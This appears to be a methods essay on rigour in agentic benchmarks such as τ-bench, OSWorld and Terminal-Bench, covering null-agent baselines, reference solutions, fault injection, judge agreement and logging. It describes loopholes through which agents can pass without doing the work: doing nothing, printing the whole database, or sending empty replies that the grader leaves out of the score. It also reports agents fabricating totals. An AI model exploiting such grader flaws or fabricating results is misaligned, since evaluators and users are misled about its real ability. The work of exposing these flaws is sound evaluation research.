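An agent that does nothing should fail the test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. Some of τ-bench's customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, but the grader checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing gets a vacuous pass. Another agent, which printed the whole database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few more tasks require only that the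 reply contain a certain text.

The same rule explains most of the points that Liu's regrading restored to the general harness, since many of the ungraded tasks only required the agent to leave the database unchanged. But on tasks that required a change, the score also rose, from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passed conversations contained the right change.

τ-bench's makers have since fixed many of its tasks, but probably not this problem. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, has corrected tasks in all three original domains, largely after outside audits, and Barres dates the release to 18 March 2026. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), that release added a language-model judge to 112 of the 114 retail tasks, but gave it something to check in only 40 of them. The airline tasks kept the old checks on the database and on required text. An agent that sends a useless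 reply and changes nothing can therefore probably still pass an airline task that calls for a refusal. For the original benchmark, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run still passed 5 of 115 retail tasks.

An agent can now also benefit from sending no reply at all. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reports that τ-bench treats persistent empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors and leaves those trials out of the score. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks even though half of its 150 trials ended in an empty reply. When Yano and colleagues counted both kinds of error as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. Counting them this way made little difference to strong models, which rarely make these errors.

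A test of fact-checking especially needs this control because it should include questions whose right answer is "there are none", and an agent that never searches gets all of these right. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a test in which agents look for drug targets in simulated patient data, includes a world with no targets. Its scorer treats a missing submission as an empty one, and six of the eight runs that earned credit there for restraint had submitted nothing. A test can avoid this by requiring a logged search before it gives credit for "none". It can also pair each such question with a nearly identical one that has an answer, so that an agent that always says "none" gets half of them wrong.

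### A reference solution

A reference solution is a known correct result, which the grader should accept. If the grader rejects it, no agent can pass the task fairly. *BIABench* (2026), a test of microscope-image analysis, fed the correct answers back through its grader, which scored them about 1.0 on every task with an answer file. As a negative control, it submitted an empty folder, which scored zero on every task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* checked that τ-bench's grader could reject a nearly correct result. A recorded run that had passed still scored 1, and the same run with one wrong database entry scored 0.

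Some τ-bench tasks have no reliable solution. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions do not say which to use, so the agent can match the expected card only by luck. Yano and colleagues found such faults in about 10% of the airline and retail tasks. After they repaired six airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those tasks rose from 27.8% to 77.8%. Their version is also in Japanese, but that does not explain the rise, because the same model scored lower in Japanese on the tasks they had not repaired. *Benchmark*, HAL's page for the original airline tasks, now has a warning that 24 of the 50 have known faults and a recommendation to use the other 26.

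Like any positive control, a reference solution can stop working over time. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 browser tasks no longer worked because the sites had changed, which made one agent's score on the browser tasks 28 points too low. Rerunning the reference solutions before each evaluation would reveal broken tasks.

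The reference solution should also run in the same environment as the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A missing system package had crashed the Claude Code harness, and repairs to the environment alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A reference solution that ran outside the harness could have passed despite the missing package.

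Graders need a fresh control when their code changes. τ²-bench lets users rescore saved runs with newer code, but the new code rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools for four files of telecom tasks, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual calls but still returned a score. Liu located the fault using a similar file that the new code recognised correctly and whose score did not change.

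### Runs with no fault

An experiment that breaks tools also needs runs in which the tools work, because otherwise an agent that always reports failure would get a perfect score. In Kraishan's fault-free trials, agents raised false alarms 26.8% of the time. Some calls in these trials still returned genuine errors, such as a failed login, and Kraishan excluded them from that rate because reporting them is correct. Agents reported 90% of these errors.

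Agents also vary from run to run when nothing is wrong. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so timeouts, after which 59.6% of trials matched, may have had no effect. Without the fault-free comparison, timeouts would seem to have ruined four tasks in ten. Renamed parameters (59.2%) and corrupted values may also have had no effect. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

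Each model needs its own baseline. Two fault-free runs matched 84.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, but only 41.7% for three of the other models. Data from live sources can also change between runs. Repeating a fixed query without the agent, as Li and colleagues did, shows how much of the variation comes from the source.

### Did the fault take effect?

A planned fault may never occur. For example, removing a tool has no effect unless the agent tries to use it. In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts took effect in 99% of trials but missing tools in only 71%. Kraishan excluded all 226 trials in which the planned fault had not occurred. In the remaining trials, agents noticed missing tools and timeouts about equally often. If the excluded trials had stayed in, and agents had reported problems in them at the fault-free rate, the detection rate for missing tools would have been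 about 73% instead of 91%, and agents would have seemed much worse at noticing a missing tool than a timeout.

Excluding these trials may bias the results, because whether the fault occurs depends on the agent's choices, and agents that happened to call the broken tool may differ from the rest. Kaynar and colleagues instead reported all 2,100 runs, including 118 in which the fault never occurred. Including those runs had little effect on the overall result. Even if agents fabricated nothing in them, the fabrication rate in the other runs would be 18.3%, compared with the published 17.3%.

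The effect on the partial-data result could be much larger. Of the 324 runs planned with this fault, it occurred in 307 but changed nothing in 84 of those, so the agent received damaged data in 223 runs. If agents never fabricated when their data were intact, the rate among those 223 was about 56%, not 38.3%. The true figure probably lies between the two. A study can report both the rate for all planned runs and the rate for runs in which the fault changed the response, so that readers can see how much the choice of runs matters.

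Before the experiment, Kraishan's software also checks on every task that the fault-free condition adds no fault, that each planned fault occurs exactly once, and that a corrupted value differs from the original but keeps its type. During the experiment, the simplest check is to save each response before and after the change and compare the two.

### Testing the judge

Both studies used language models to label what agents had done, and both checked the labels. Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand without seeing the model's labels. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

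κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. With three labels (no reaction, noticed, and noticed but explained away), κ was only 0.47. With two labels, for whether the agent treated the result as a problem, the judge and Kraishan agreed on 85.9% of trials and κ was 0.69. Kraishan based the conclusions only on the two-label version.

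An unreliable judge can hide a real difference. If it mislabels a random fraction e of trials, the measured gap between two detection rates is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e at 14%, a true gap of 45 points would appear as about 32.

Kaynar and colleagues first had two models sort runs by behaviour, such as getting stuck in repeated calls or drifting from the goal. The models agreed on 67% of runs (κ = 0.58). When the models instead compared each final answer with the known truth, they agreed on 94% (κ = 0.91), so the researchers used that method. But both judges were Claude models and may make the same mistakes. Kraishan's comparison with a human is better evidence of accuracy, although the human was the study's author. Testers can also give a judge answers whose correct labels they already know, which is a control in the usual sense.

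### Simulated or live tools

Li and colleagues argue that tests with simulated tools cannot measure how agents handle silent failures. Live APIs are unstable, so some benchmarks replace them with a local copy or a language model that imitates the API. The imitation follows the API's documentation, which rarely includes the fact that the server ignores filters it cannot parse. A simulated people-search service would therefore probably return an error or a sensible count for the range "51-200", which the real service ignored. The agent never encounters the fault, so its score does not measure how it would respond.

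This is a good argument against simulators built only from documentation, but Li and colleagues go too far when they write that no documentation describes ignored parameters, because HL7's standard for health records does. A simulator can also learn from real traffic. MirrorAPI, a simulator that Li and colleagues criticise, was trained on requests and responses from more than 7,000 endpoints, and it could reproduce silent failures if those requests included malformed ones.

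Injected faults are useful because researchers know the right answer and can repeat the same fault with every model. Kaynar and colleagues could call an answer fabricated only because they knew the correct total. On a live service, researchers may not know the right count, and it may change during the test. Kaynar and colleagues injected their faults into real tools because they object to fully simulated ones. But researchers can inject only the faults they think of. AgentNoiseBench simulates five kinds of tool fault, but Li and colleagues point out that an ignored filter is not one of them.

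Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark developers to freeze the environment at release, but Li and colleagues argue for using live services. Stored live responses are only a partial compromise, because they don't cover queries that nobody sent during the recording. A better approach is to use live services to find out which faults occur, and then inject those faults into a controlled copy to see how agents respond. Dip and colleagues did both when they measured how 15 public APIs handle misnamed filters and tested agents on a catalogue with the same fault.

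### What to record for each probe

Researchers often leave failed probes out of their reports. Gundelach and colleagues examined 81 papers from 2020 to 2025 on studies that used automated browsers to visit websites. Of these papers, 83% did not discuss blocking, and only 5% gave a blocking rate. Because many popular sites refuse automated browsers, an absence of blocking is unlikely to explain most of these omissions. Liu cites a similar audit of 50 code repositories for agent research, none of which reported failed or skipped runs.

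The way an evaluation counts pages that the agent cannot load can change the result considerably. Suppose an agent checks 100 claims against their sources. It finds support for 60, finds no support for 15, and cannot load the pages for the other 25. The share of supported claims is 60% if the blocked pages count as unsupported, and 80% if they are left out. Neither figure is reliable, because blocking depends on which company delivers a site and the missing sources are therefore not a random sample. The evaluation should report all three counts.

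The log must also record who made each call, so that anyone studying how the agent worked doesn't mistake the grader's actions for the agent's. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final state by replaying the reference solution in the agent's environment, which adds the solution's actions to the agent's record. Liu found such actions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records. 58 records contained the complete correct sequence even though the agent had called no tools.

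| What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The exact request, the account and the time | Repeating the query, or running a control with the same filters |
| Who sent it: the agent, the simulated user or the grader | Separating the agent's work from the test's |
| The network location, browser version, display mode, browser identification and request rate | Finding out whether the set-up caused a refusal |
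| The status code, final address, full response and any call identifier | Checking whether a success code came with an answer |
| The text that the agent received | Detecting data that the harness cut or changed |
| Any planned fault, and whether it changed the response | Calculating rates for the runs that the fault affected |
| The controls, their expected and actual results, and their times | Judging whether an empty result counts |
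| The outcome: found, empty, blocked, failed or not attempted | Keeping failures out of the count of zeros |

For each run, the log also needs to record the grader's version and whether the grader scored the run. Testers should remove passwords and access tokens before publishing such logs.
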